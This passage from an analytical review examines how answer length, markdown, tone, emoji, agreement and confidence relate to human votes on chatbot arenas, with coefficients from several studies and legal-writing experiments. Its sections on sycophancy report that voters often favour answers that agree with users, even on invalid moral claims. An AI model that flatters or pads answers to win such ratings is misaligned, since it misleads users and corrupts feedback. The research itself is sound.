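How far a model moves in the ranking depends on the coefficients and on how unusual its answers are. Claude 3 Opus gained eight places from the formatting adjustment and only two from the length adjustment, so it probably used much less markdown than its rivals but wrote answers of nearly ordinary length. Grok-2-mini, a small model from xAI, lost nine places under either adjustment, so its answers were presumably long and heavily formatted.

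Changes in rank can exaggerate changes in score. Five models shared sixth place in the raw ranking, and a model that loses enough points to leave such a group can drop behind many others at once. But the pattern was much the same on hard prompts, where GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 5th to 13th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th.

In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) found that formatting predicted Arena votes about as well as length did. They took 10,000 English conversations from the same summer, June to August 2024, and had one of Google's Gemini models decide which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait. They then scored how well those choices matched the votes, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. More structured formatting scored 0.17 and greater verbosity 0.16. If every pair differed in verbosity, 0.16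 would mean that the wordier answer won 58% of the time. They tested each trait separately, so the formatting score includes any overlap with length, as in LMSYS's formatting-only regression.

### 137,000 French votes

The most detailed study of presentation in arena votes uses data from Compar:IA, a site that the French Ministry of Culture and the government's digital directorate opened to the public in October 2024. Users can continue the conversation for several turns before they vote. Zilinskas and colleagues took the site's July 2026 release and kept 137,293 French conversations with a decisive vote. They ranked the 116 models with at least 100 battles.

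The researchers reconstructed each answer as it stood at the moment of the vote. In 11% of the conversations, the user kept talking to the models after voting, and counting those later turns would have included text the user had not seen when voting. The researchers also removed the hidden reasoning that some models write before they answer.

They dropped ties, so their estimates cover only votes in which people chose a winner. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* that ties made up about 35% of Arena votes between models from different developers up to August 2024.

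Zilinskas and colleagues fitted a model for each formatting feature alone, then one for all of them together, and finally a joint model that added length and several measures of language. The table gives the change in the odds of winning for an answer one standard deviation higher than its rival on a feature. Emoji, the fifth formatting feature, had a small positive estimate.

| Feature | Alone | All formatting | Formatting, length and language |
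|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (may be chance) |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (may be chance) | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |

For two equally strong models, 19% higher odds mean winning 54.3% of battles instead of 50%, and 11% higher odds mean winning 52.6%. These advantages are modest, worth about 30 and 18 rating points. The joint model uses 127,092 battles because some answers lacked a language measurement. The missing battles don't explain the drop for bold, since the formatting-only estimate on those same 127,092 battles was 20.4%.

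Vocabulary variety has the largest positive estimate in the joint model. A program counts the different words in a 50-word window, divides by 50, slides the window along the answer and averages the results, so repetitive answers score low. The measure has almost no correlation with length, and its estimate stayed between 11.7% and 13.3% when the researchers left out common function words or capitalised words, or used another measure of variety. Voters may dislike repetition, or they may like the technical terms and specific details that add new words, so Zilinskas and colleagues avoid calling the quality "richness".

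The 8.3% for length probably understates how strongly longer answers tended to win. The joint model also includes a cruder measure of variety, the number of different words divided by the total number of words in the answer. "Open the valve, then close the valve" has five different words out of seven, or 0.71. The ratio falls as a text grows, because common words recur, so it partly measures length. A higher ratio went with 26.3% lower odds of winning, so the model assigns some of the advantage of long answers to their low ratios. When the researchers added length to the formatting features without the language measures, length had the largest coefficient, as it had in LMSYS's regression.

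Differences between models account for much of the rest. In the joint regression, controlling for each model's strength reduced the estimate for bold from 29.1% to 11.0% and the estimate for vocabulary variety from 32.3% to 16.8%. Models that voters like tend to use more bold and more varied words, so an analysis that ignores which model wrote each answer can attribute a strong model's wins to its style.

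### When presentation matters more

Bold text was much less strongly linked to votes in longer conversations. When the user had sent only one message before voting, one standard deviation of extra bold was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning. After two or more messages, it was associated with 7.4% higher odds. This comparison caps extreme differences, which alone raises the overall estimate for bold from 19.0% to 22.3%. The estimates for headings and code blocks also fell in longer conversations, but the small drop for lists could be due to chance.

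Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that bold and headings help readers find the main points. These cues may count for less once the voter has also seen how each model follows instructions and responds to corrections. But users choose whether to continue, and those who do may have different tasks or have received different answers. Allowing the effect of formatting to vary by subject left the contrast almost unchanged, although differences within these broad subjects could still contribute.

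Part of the drop could also come from how the counts are added up. They cover everything the model wrote before the vote, and ten extra bold phrases are easier to miss across five replies than in one. But length is added up the same way, and its estimate in the joint model fell only from 10.9% to 7.7%, a difference that could be chance, while the estimate for bold fell from 15.8% to 3.1%. Adding up the counts therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole drop for bold.

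Extra length mattered most among short answers on Compar:IA, where the median answer had 691 tokens. Among shorter answers, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with 6.3% among longer ones. Vocabulary variety showed the opposite pattern, with increases of 4.5% for shorter answers and 16.5% for longer ones. Perhaps a second paragraph often adds something the voter wanted, while a tenth adds little unless it says something new. The result also supports Arena's decision to measure the difference in length between two answers relative to their combined length.

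The estimate for bold was positive in all 14 subjects with enough votes, from 15.0% for education to 63.7% for politics and government. Subjects with fewer votes have wide margins of error, so their order is uncertain. The estimates varied more by task. Bold was associated with 38.9% higher odds for requests for advice, 34.7% for summaries and 15.1% for writing tasks. For translations the estimate was −11.8%, but its margin of error includes zero.

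Image battles on Arena also show large differences between tasks. Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024), in *VisionArena*, released 30,000 battles from February to September 2024 in which visitors uploaded a picture and asked about it. They estimated style coefficients separately for several kinds of request:

| Request | Length | Bold | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
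| Describing the image | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Creative writing | 0.36 | −0.04 | 0.12 |
| Humour | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Coding | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Homework | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Identifying something in the image | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

A coefficient of 0.46 means that, between equally strong models, a description one standard deviation longer than its rival would win 61% of the time. For homework, the figure would be 55%. Lists and headings had coefficients close to zero or slightly negative.

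Chou and colleagues suspect that style decides more votes on image descriptions because most models can describe a picture adequately. When both answers are acceptable, voters have to choose on other grounds. Voters chose "both are bad" in only 11% of image-description battles, compared with 31% of homework battles.

This explanation is plausible, but a longer description may also cover more of the picture. If one model mentions a dog on a beach and another adds the storm clouds and a child chasing the dog, the second has done more of what the visitor asked. The count of named entities (named people, places and other things) captures only some of this extra content, and would miss both the clouds and the child. The high length coefficient for descriptions therefore doesn't show how many votes went to padding.

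### Why these estimates are not causal

Each battle compared two separate answers rather than two versions of the same text, so an answer with more bold usually differs from its rival in detail and accuracy too. Estimating a separate strength for each model controls only for differences that stay the same across battles.

Compar:IA's data do not show whether each answer was correct. They also contain no user identifiers, so the researchers could not tell whether a few frequent voters with strong tastes had an outsized influence. The main results held up in two checks. One check used only the 72% of battles in which the site had chosen the models at random. The joint model's estimates were then 12.4% for bold and 16.0% for vocabulary variety, close to the original figures. The estimate for length fell from 8.3% to 5.0%, another sign that it is less stable.

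The study also found that bold text was associated with 20.3% higher odds of winning in battles between low-ranked models and 13.5% higher odds in battles between high-ranked ones. This comparison is partly circular because the same votes were used to rank the models and to estimate the effect of bold, so the difference may not mean that formatting helps most when the content is poor.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of people's ratings outside the arenas, controlled for the prompt, the model and the answer's position on the screen. One standard deviation of extra length was still associated with 5.56 more rating points, and lists and headings with 1.93 more. But the extra length could be padding or a better explanation, so even comparing answers from the same model to the same prompt would not separate the two.

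### How far the rankings move

Adjusting for formatting alone hardly changed Compar:IA's overall ranking. The raw and adjusted ratings had a correlation of 0.985. After the joint adjustment, the correlation fell to 0.931, and 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places.

Even the formatting adjustment moved some models many places. Mistral Large 2512 fell from 3rd to 24th and Mistral Small 2603 from 9th to 33rd, while OpenAI's GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th. The joint adjustment moved them down 33 places, down 35 and up 43, respectively. The correlation can still be high because it depends heavily on the wide gap between the best and worst models, while a change of a few points can move a model near the middle many places.

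The Compar:IA website, which applies its own adjustment for length and formatting by default, showed even larger changes in rank on July 27, 2026. Switching the adjustment on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that expecting GPT-5.3 to be the better model doesn't validate the adjusted ranking, though it makes that ranking more believable. Their comparison with benchmarks did not settle which ranking is more accurate.

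Adding more style features barely improved the predictions. A formula with the models' strengths and the formatting features correctly classified 63.5% of battles. Adding length raised this to 63.7%, and adding the language measures raised it to 64.2%. The researchers tested each formula on the same battles they had used to fit it, so the improvement on new votes could be even smaller.

Style can influence votes substantially even though accounting for it improves accuracy only slightly. Suppose a model uses bold in every answer and wins 5% more of its battles as a result. Its raw strength already includes those wins, so a formula without a term for bold predicts them just as well. Adding the term attributes the wins to bold instead, which can greatly lower the model's adjusted score but barely changes the predictions. Accuracy improves only when a model's style varies between battles in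 a way that helps to predict the vote.

Rankings on Showdown also changed after Scale AI adjusted for style. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of battles, while one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. In *RSI Arena* (2026), a much smaller experiment, the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. These raw win rates measure the effect of length less well than a style coefficient does, because they also include the advantage of strong models that happen to write more.

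Showdown's September 2025 ranking shows what happens when the adjustments cover one feature at a time:

| Model | Raw | Length | Markdown | Loading time | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 11 | 9 |

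Google's Gemini models wrote the longest answers on the site and lost the most from the length adjustment. OpenAI's o3 rose from 9th to 5th after the markdown adjustment. Its API often returned plain text, which Scale AI showed to voters unchanged, so o3's raw score partly reflected a default that developers could change with an instruction. This is a good reason to look at the adjusted score as well.

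Users also favoured answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but accepts that something unmeasured could explain the result. Models that reason at length before answering are slow, and some of their answers may be better. If so, adjusting for loading time would remove part of the benefit of that reasoning.

### Arena's votes in 2025

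Arena's July 2025 release can be used to look for changes since the first analysis. It includes the full text of conversations from battles that took place between April 17 and July 25, 2025. Bakshi and colleagues counted 135,634 votes on 53 models in the release. Just over half of the prompts were in English, 37% were classified as hard and 26% involved coding.

LMArena found that its style coefficients stayed fairly stable over time, even though the share of hard prompts and coding grew substantially. The length preference that LMSYS measured in 2024 was therefore probably not specific to that summer's models or questions. Voters' taste could still have changed despite the stable coefficients if the lengths of competing answers had become more alike or more varied.

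In an independent blog post, Liu (2026) tried to predict the winners of 98,000 battles from this release using 11 features of the text, without the models' identities. Word count was the strongest predictor, but its coefficient fell from 0.58 to 0.14 in battles between models with similar win rates. Some of the apparent effect of length may therefore come from strong models writing longer answers than weak ones. Liu's regression can't test this properly because it has no terms for model strength. Repeating the split between close and uneven battles with those terms included would be a useful check.

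### Why the arenas give different numbers

Longer answers do better in all the arenas, and wherever analysts published rankings with and without the adjustment, some models with long or heavily formatted answers ranked lower with it. Length has by far the largest estimate in both of Arena's analyses, but on Compar:IA the joint estimate for bold is larger than the one for length.

| Votes | Difference in length | Length coefficient | Largest markdown coefficient |
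|---|---|---|---|
| Arena text, 2024 | Relative to total length | 0.249 | Lists, 0.031 |
| Arena images, 2024 | Normalised | 0.27 | Bold, 0.05 |
| Compar:IA, release of July 2026 | In tokens | 0.080 | Bold, 0.104 |

The Compar:IA figures in this table are the joint estimates of 8.3% and 11.0%, converted to log odds. Scale AI reported only the direction of each effect for Showdown.

Much of the contrast could come from the units. Zilinskas and colleagues warn that their coefficients are not numerically comparable with LMSYS's, because they standardised the plain difference between two counts and LMSYS standardised the difference divided by the sum. Suppose one standard deviation is a relative difference of 0.33 on Arena and a gap of 500 tokens on Compar:IA. The two length coefficients would then give these advantages to the longer answer:

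| Lengths in tokens | Arena, 2024 | Compar:IA, joint model |
|---|---|---|
| 600 and 300 | 43 points | 8 points |
| 2,000 and 1,000 | 43 points | 28 points |
| 3,300 and 3,000 | 6 points | 8 points |

The Arena coefficient is three times as large, but in the last row it gives the smaller advantage. The choice of units affects the bold coefficients in a similar way. When one response has no bold, Arena's measure counts twenty bold phrases in the other the same as one, while Compar:IA's counts them twenty times as much. If voters respond to the amount of bold, Arena's measure would capture the effect less precisely and produce a smaller coefficient.

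The length coefficient also depends on which other features are in the regression. LMSYS's regression has no language measures, so its length coefficient includes the effects of everything correlated with length except markdown. Zilinskas and colleagues divided the same kind of advantage among length and several overlapping measures. A fair comparison would at least use the same features for both sites.

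A smaller coefficient can also mean that the answers were more alike. *SciArena* (2025), a study of an arena for questions about scientific literature, reports a length coefficient of 0.141, compared with 0.33 for Arena's search battles. It concludes that its voters have less of a length bias. But SciArena rewrites the models' answers into a standard format before showing them. If this also brings their lengths closer together, the coefficient would be lower even if its voters had the same tastes as Arena's.

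Newer models have probably changed the estimates as well. The average answer had 214 tokens in an early collection of a million chats from LMSYS and 394 in Chou and colleagues' image battles, while the median on Compar:IA was 691. On Compar:IA, extra length was associated with a much smaller advantage among longer answers than among shorter ones. If that holds elsewhere, a site where most answers are already long would show a weaker effect per extra token, regardless of its voters' tastes. However, French text often takes more tokens than English, which explains part of the difference between 394 and 691.

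It is unknown whether French-speaking voters care more about bold text than English-speaking voters do. The Compar:IA study has no English battles for comparison, and its users differ from Arena's in other ways that nobody has measured. The image battles provide weak evidence that language matters. The ranking for Vietnamese conversations was among those that changed most after style control, but several models in it had fewer than 100 votes.

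Arena's 2025 release would allow a better test. It contains the full text of French and English battles from the same site and months, so researchers could apply the Compar:IA measures to both languages and estimate the effects in the same units.

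## Vote records on emoji, warmth, confidence and agreement

Warmth and confidence can't be counted by a simple program the way bold phrases and list items can, so researchers studying them in past votes usually ask a language model to label the answers. The model can mislabel answers, which adds a source of error. There are also fewer analyses to compare than for length and formatting.

### Five levels of tone

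Arena's own analysis of tone, called sentiment control, dates from April 2025. Chen and colleagues gave one of Google's Gemini models the whole conversation and had it sort the chatbot's side into one of five categories. "Very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic or cheerful, "positive" meant friendly and supportive, and "neutral" meant calm and factual. "Negative" meant slightly dismissive or mildly critical, and "very negative" meant angry or sarcastic. The instructions told the model to ignore the user's messages and whether the subject was happy or sad, so a kind answer about a funeral could count as positive.

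The researchers then added the labels and the number of emoji to the style-control regression. They also ran it with tone and emoji as the only style features:

| Feature | Coefficient, all features | Worth in points | Coefficient, tone and emoji only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | 41.4 | – |
| Headings | 0.0290 | 5.0 | – |
| Lists | 0.0201 | 3.5 | – |
| Bold | 0.0135 | 2.3 | – |
| Emoji | −0.0039 | −0.7 | −0.0048 |
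| Very positive | 0.0285 | 5.0 | 0.0419 |
| Positive | 0.0146 | 2.5 | 0.0262 |
| Neutral | −0.0258 | −4.5 | −0.0463 |
| Negative | −0.0428 | −7.4 | −0.0516 |
| Very negative | −0.0034 | −0.6 | 0.0008 |

An increase of one standard deviation in the "very positive" label adds 5 points, the same as for headings and about an eighth as much as for length. Chen and colleagues write that positive tone keeps a "strong positive effect" even without the formatting features. But the larger of the two positive coefficients in that regression, 0.0419, would raise a model's win rate only from 50% to 51%. The effect is better described as small, although 5 points was also the leader's margin over second place in Arena's November 2026 text ranking.

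The comparison with length may understate the effect of tone, because an answer either has a label or doesn't. Chen and colleagues don't say how they coded the labels, but if each counts as 1 or 0, the difference between two answers is 1, 0 or −1. The standard deviation of that difference is the square root of the share of battles in which only one answer has the label. If that share is 10% for "very positive", the standard deviation is 0.32, and the effect of a full switch to that tone is about three times the coefficient.

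If the share for "neutral" is 40%, replacing a neutral answer with a very positive one adds 0.0285 ÷ 0.32 + 0.0258 ÷ 0.63, or 0.13, to the log odds. That is 23 points, about half the gain from doubling an answer's length in the worked example based on the 2024 estimates. The true figure could be higher or lower, since Chen and colleagues don't report how common each tone was, and a rarer label would make the gain larger.

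### Why the unadjusted win rates look larger

Chen and colleagues also counted how often each tone beat the others, without adjusting for anything. Each cell in the next table gives the win rate of the tone on the left against the tone at the top.

| | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 57% | 78% | 64% | 55% | – |
| Positive | 60% | 71% | 59% | – | 45% |
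| Neutral | 46% | 64% | – | 41% | 36% |
| Negative | 35% | – | 36% | 29% | 22% |
| Very negative | – | 65% | 54% | 40% | 43% |

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 98 points, about four times the 23 points in the example above. Much of the difference probably comes from the models behind the answers. Chen and colleagues remark that recent models seem more emotionally expressive than their predecessors, and recent models are usually better too. If the very positive answers came from models 70 points stronger on average, they would win 60% of their battles even if no voter cared about tone. The regression removes this advantage.

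Cheerful answers also seem to be longer or more heavily formatted. Adding length and markdown to the regression shrinks the "very positive" coefficient by about a third and the "positive" and "neutral" coefficients by more than 40%.

Some votes against a cold tone may actually be votes against a refusal to answer. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, searched Arena's votes and six other datasets for patterns without deciding in advance what to look for. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that picks out recurring patterns, to find ways in which paired answers differed. A language model described each pattern, and a regression estimated its link to the vote, controlling for the difference in word count. The strongest pattern on Arena was a dislike of refusals. Refusing to answer lowered the predicted win rate by 31 points. A curt refusal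 could easily count as "slightly dismissive", Arena's description of a negative tone.

Refusals can also move a ranking much further than the tone coefficients suggest. Movva and colleagues found that many of the refusals in these battles were correct responses to toxic requests, while the other answer often contained unsafe content. When they reversed votes against such refusals, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, and 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points.

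Surprisingly, very negative answers beat both negative and neutral ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that this reflects prompts such as "roast me", where the visitor asks for mockery and rewards the model that delivers it. If so, the harsh tone is part of the answer's substance, since a friendly answer would fail the task. The explanation is plausible, but they don't break down the win rates by prompt. A coefficient close to zero would fit this explanation, because gains on roasts could cancel losses on other prompts.

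### Do emoji win votes?

Vote records give little support to the idea that emoji win votes by themselves, although an emoji-heavy experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick drew attention to emoji on Arena in April 2025. In Arena's regression, a one-standard-deviation increase in emoji lowered a model's score by less than a point. Chen and colleagues give no margin of error, so the true effect could be zero or slightly positive.

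The Gemini model could see the emoji when it labeled each answer's tone, and they may well have led it to label some answers as more enthusiastic. The emoji coefficient therefore measures only what emoji add when two answers have the same tone label. If emoji please voters by making an answer feel cheerful, the regression attributes that benefit to the "very positive" label instead.

On Compar:IA, the French arena, the estimates for emoji are positive but small. Zilinskas and colleagues found that one standard deviation of extra emoji was associated with 8.8% higher odds of winning when emoji were the only style feature in the model. The estimate fell to 3.5% (margin of error 1.5% to 5.4%) when they included the other formatting features, and to 3.3% in the joint model with length and language. Between two otherwise equally strong models, 3.3% higher odds means winning 50.8% of battles, an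 advantage of about 6 rating points.

The two sites' results don't necessarily conflict. The French regression has no measure of tone, so its emoji estimate may partly reflect voters' liking for cheerful answers. The sites also use different units for differences in emoji, as they do for bold. Even the 8.8% effect would be worth only about 15 points.

Emoji were also too rare in 2024 to decide many battles. Findeis and colleagues examined 10,000 English battles from that summer, and the two answers differed in emoji use in only about 2% of them. The answer with more emoji won about 54% of those roughly 200 battles, which could easily be chance.

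### Friendly, polite or funny

"Warmth" covers several qualities, and Arena's voters don't seem to value them equally. Findeis and colleagues' annotator, a Gemini model, also compared the answers on these qualities. The score for each trait multiplies agreement with the votes by the share of pairs in which the trait applies, so a rare trait scores close to zero even if it matters when it occurs. Separating the two parts gives these approximate win rates:

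| Trait | Pairs in which the answers differ | Win rate of the answer with more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 42% | 51% |
| Friendliness | 36% | 53% |
| Empathy | 26% | 54% |
| Enthusiasm | 18% | 59% |
| Complimenting the user's question | 17% | 57% |
| Casual language | 12% | 60% |
| Humour | 5% | 69% |

Politeness and friendliness made little difference, but the funnier answer won more than two-thirds of the time. These win rates include any advantage from length or a stronger model, so they probably overstate the effect of enthusiasm, as Arena's unadjusted win rates do. The figure for humour may partly reflect requests for jokes, where being funny is the task.

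Movva and colleagues found a similar preference with length held constant. Arena's voters favoured an informal, expressive tone, with jokes, exclamations and emoji. Even a flippant joke in place of real advice raised an answer's predicted chance of winning. The researchers had removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, so the result applies to questions where tone can matter most. They didn't adjust for the strength of the models.

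Arena voters' preference for informality did not hold in PRISM, a dataset in which participants discussed contentious subjects such as abortion and religion with chatbots. An informal tone had the largest negative effect there of any trait that Movva and colleagues compared across datasets. Findeis and colleagues also found that PRISM's participants preferred more polite and less casual answers. People may reasonably want a joke from a chatbot they are trying out but not in a conversation about abortion. Arena's votes are therefore a poor guide to how informal a chatbot should be in general.

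### Agreement with the user

An answer that agrees with the user may be right. To separate warranted from unwarranted agreement, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (*From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026) first assessed whether the user's claim was true or justified. Suppose a user writes, "I read my partner's messages because he was acting oddly, so I did nothing wrong." One answer calls this a breach of trust, and the other says that anyone would have done the same. The second answer is more agreeable, and its agreement is sycophantic if the user's claim is invalid.

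Researchers at Meta sampled up to 50,000 Chatbot Arena votes and kept the 12,759 comparisons in which the user had made at least one claim. A Gemini model labelled each claim's validity and scored each answer's agreeableness from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). The winning answer was more agreeable than the losing one in 28.4% of comparisons, equally agreeable in 51.8% and less agreeable in 19.8%. When two answers differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won 59% of the time.

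Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grading method matched the majority view of three authors on 92% of 299 prompts and answers, and the adjudicated labels of five experts on 93% of another 99. The aggregate gap also stayed positive when two other language models did the grading. However, they didn't adjust for length, tone or model strength, so the more agreeable answers may also have had other advantages.

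The gap varied with the kind of claim and the source of the votes. The next table shows it in percentage points for Arena, HH-RLHF (crowdworkers' choices collected by Anthropic) and Community Alignment (which has annotators from five countries).

| User's claim | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
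| Valid, about the user's actions or work | +11.5 | +15.1 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +7.8 | +9.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak, confined to particular kinds of claim and often largest where agreement is appropriate. This fits the three datasets together better than it fits Arena alone. The largest Arena gap in the table is for invalid moral claims, where a good answer should dispute the claim. The Arena gap also rose from 7.8 points when the stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high.

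There are reasons to be cautious about the 23.4-point gap. The researchers reported every category with more than 100 comparisons, and one near that size would have a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way. The gap would still be clearly above zero, but it might not be larger than the gap for valid factual claims. The winning answers on Arena were also only slightly more likely overall than the losing ones to agree inappropriately. An answer can be gentler than its rival and still tell the user that reading the messages was wrong.

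Other analyses of Arena votes disagree about whether agreement helps. Findeis and colleagues' annotator marked one answer as agreeing more with the user in 11% of pairs, and that answer won about 66% of the time. In the 5% of pairs where one answer agreed more with a user who was factually wrong, that answer won about 65% of the time. Liu found no significant link between a sycophancy score and winning, but the regression used only surface features of the text, which can't show whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

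Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, looked for a subtler kind of flattery in requests for personal advice. Their test, ELEPHANT, measures how far an answer protects the user's self-image. They applied four of its measures to preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests:

| Measure | Example of the behaviour | Higher in preferred answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | Telling the user that the feeling is understandable | Yes |
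| Indirect language | Offering a suggestion where a firm instruction was possible | Yes |
| Indirect action | Advising the user to take a breath but not to leave a bad relationship | No difference found |
| Accepting the user's framing | Giving tips for fearlessness to someone with good reason to be afraid | No difference found |

Cheng and colleagues class emotional validation and indirect language as matters of wording, and the other two as content. People may therefore prefer more kindly worded advice without preferring weaker advice. But the test was unlikely to detect a preference about framing if both answers usually accepted the user's premises. In a separate test on personal advice, eight models accepted the user's premises in 90% of their answers.

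This evidence about arenas is also indirect. About two-thirds of the requests came from PRISM, and 99 came from UltraFeedback, where an AI model supplied the preferences. Only 359 came from LMSYS's collection of chats. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a later version of the ELEPHANT study found more social sycophancy in preferred answers across four datasets, but the differences were small.

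### Confidence and hedging

Direct evidence on whether arena voters reward confidence is limited. None of Arena's five tones measures certainty, and Liu included a hedging score but doesn't discuss its result. The main figures come from Findeis and colleagues, whose annotator found a difference in confidence in 43% of pairs. The more confident answer won about 62% of those pairs. In the 27% of pairs where one answer acknowledged its limitations or uncertainty more, that answer won only 41% of the time.

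Confidence and correctness often go together, since a model may hedge when it doesn't know the answer, so these win rates don't show that a confident manner alone sways voters. The annotator tended to pick the same answer as more confident and more factually correct, and the answer it rated more correct won about 68% of the time. Findeis and colleagues warn that the annotator's own biases may exaggerate this overlap.

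Confidence is also hard to label. Two of the researchers independently judged 101 pairs, and when both thought confidence was relevant, they chose the same answer 67% of the time, compared with 89% for verbosity. Language models also give conflicting labels. On the same set of answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Chat less confident than the older GPT-4o, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 rated it much more confident.

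Older data from outside the arenas suggest that readers penalize hedging but don't reward emphatic certainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined four preference datasets used to train an open-source reward model. Expressions of doubt, such as "I think", appeared in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Emphatic expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. Plain statements did better than either. Participants in the study's experiments interpreted plain statements as confident, so an answer may seem confident simply because it doesn't hedge.

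The kind of question probably matters too. In HH-RLHF, Movva and colleagues found that expressing uncertainty or deflecting lowered the predicted win rate by 14 points compared with a direct answer. On PRISM's contentious subjects, asserting a definite opinion lowered it by 8 points, but declining to give any opinion lowered it by 14. In the advice requests that Cheng and colleagues studied, the preferred answers contained more indirect language, a category that includes hedging in their test. A reader who dislikes "I think the capital is Canberra" may still welcome "you might consider talking to her", and counting both as hedging would hide that difference.

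## Experiments that change how an answer is presented

When one answer in a vote record is longer or more confident than its rival, the two usually differ in other ways too. In an experiment, researchers choose what to change about an answer and measure the effect on people's judgements. Changing only the presentation is difficult, because a model told to write more or to sound more certain will also change what it tells the reader.

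### Making the weaker answer longer

The most direct test of length comes from *JudgmentBench*, a set of legal tasks such as analysing a court order or revising a contract clause. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote documents for each task at three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate", following instructions about qualities such as precision and depth of analysis. Practising lawyers then chose the better of two documents. They picked the higher-level document 66.9% of the time, but the higher-level document was nearly always longer. A typical excellent document had twice as many words as an intermediate one.

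To separate length from quality, the researchers made the weaker document the longer one. They kept the excellent document and had the model write a new version of the weaker one, which was longer than the excellent document by about as many words as the old version had been shorter. If the excellent document had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the new version would have about 1,400. Twelve lawyers then judged 300 of their earlier pairs again.

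| Excellent document compared with | Pairs | Chose excellent when it was longer | Chose excellent when it was shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| Either | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The researchers split the original preference into a part associated with length, L, and a remainder, Q:

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

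L is half the difference between the two win rates, or 13.3 percentage points. Q is 7.0 points because the win rates average 57.0%, which is 7.0 points above chance. The excellent documents originally beat chance by 20.3 points, and length is associated with 13.3 of those points, or about 66%. This split is imprecise because it depends on only twelve lawyers, and the remaining share could be anywhere from 6% to 57%.

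*JudgmentBench* warns that this split does not isolate a bias towards length. The calculation assumes that Q stayed the same when the model rewrote the weaker document. But a model given 1,400 words instead of 600 may add arguments it had left out, and a lawyer could reasonably prefer the fuller version. If length alone added only 8.3 points, and the new arguments cut the excellent documents' lead in quality from 12 points to 2, the win rates would still have been 70.3% and 43.7%. If the model instead padded the new versions and made them worse, the calculation understates the effect of length.

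Which document was longer seemed to matter more than how much longer it was. In the original comparisons, the lawyers chose the higher-level document 64.0% of the time when the difference in length was smallest (up to 337 words) and 65.7% of the time when it was largest (over 961 words). Style control assumes that a longer answer's advantage grows with the relative difference in length. If arena voters behaved like these lawyers, style control would correct too little for small differences and too much for large ones.

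The lawyers spent a median of 1.9 minutes on each comparison, although the two documents typically differed in length by about 600 words. *JudgmentBench* acknowledges that they may have saved time with shortcuts such as favouring the longer document.

### Fluent answers with false claims

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) tested which flaws people notice. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve ways. Some answers were correct, some had factual errors of varying severity, and some had spelling or grammar mistakes. Each kind came in versions of about 100 and 50 words. Wu and Aji checked the answers by hand and edited those that lacked the intended flaws. One answer with major errors, about coping with stress, recommended ten cups of coffee a day.

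In 5,280 comparisons, 377 paid crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk chose the better answer or declared a tie. Twenty people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, whom Wu and Aji call experts, judged a sample of 200 pairs. The ratings use the same 400-point chess scale as the arenas, and each kind of answer started with a rating of 1,000.

| Kind of answer | Crowd, 100 words | Crowd, 50 words | Experts, 100 words | Experts, 50 words |
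|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,091 | 970 | 1,162 | 1,029 |
| One minor factual error | 1,074 | 1,002 | 1,137 | 964 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1,032 | 952 | 1,024 | 873 |
| Several major factual errors | 1,025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1,041 | 941 | 1,138 | 986 |
| Grammar mistakes | 1,015 | 921 | 1,108 | 855 |

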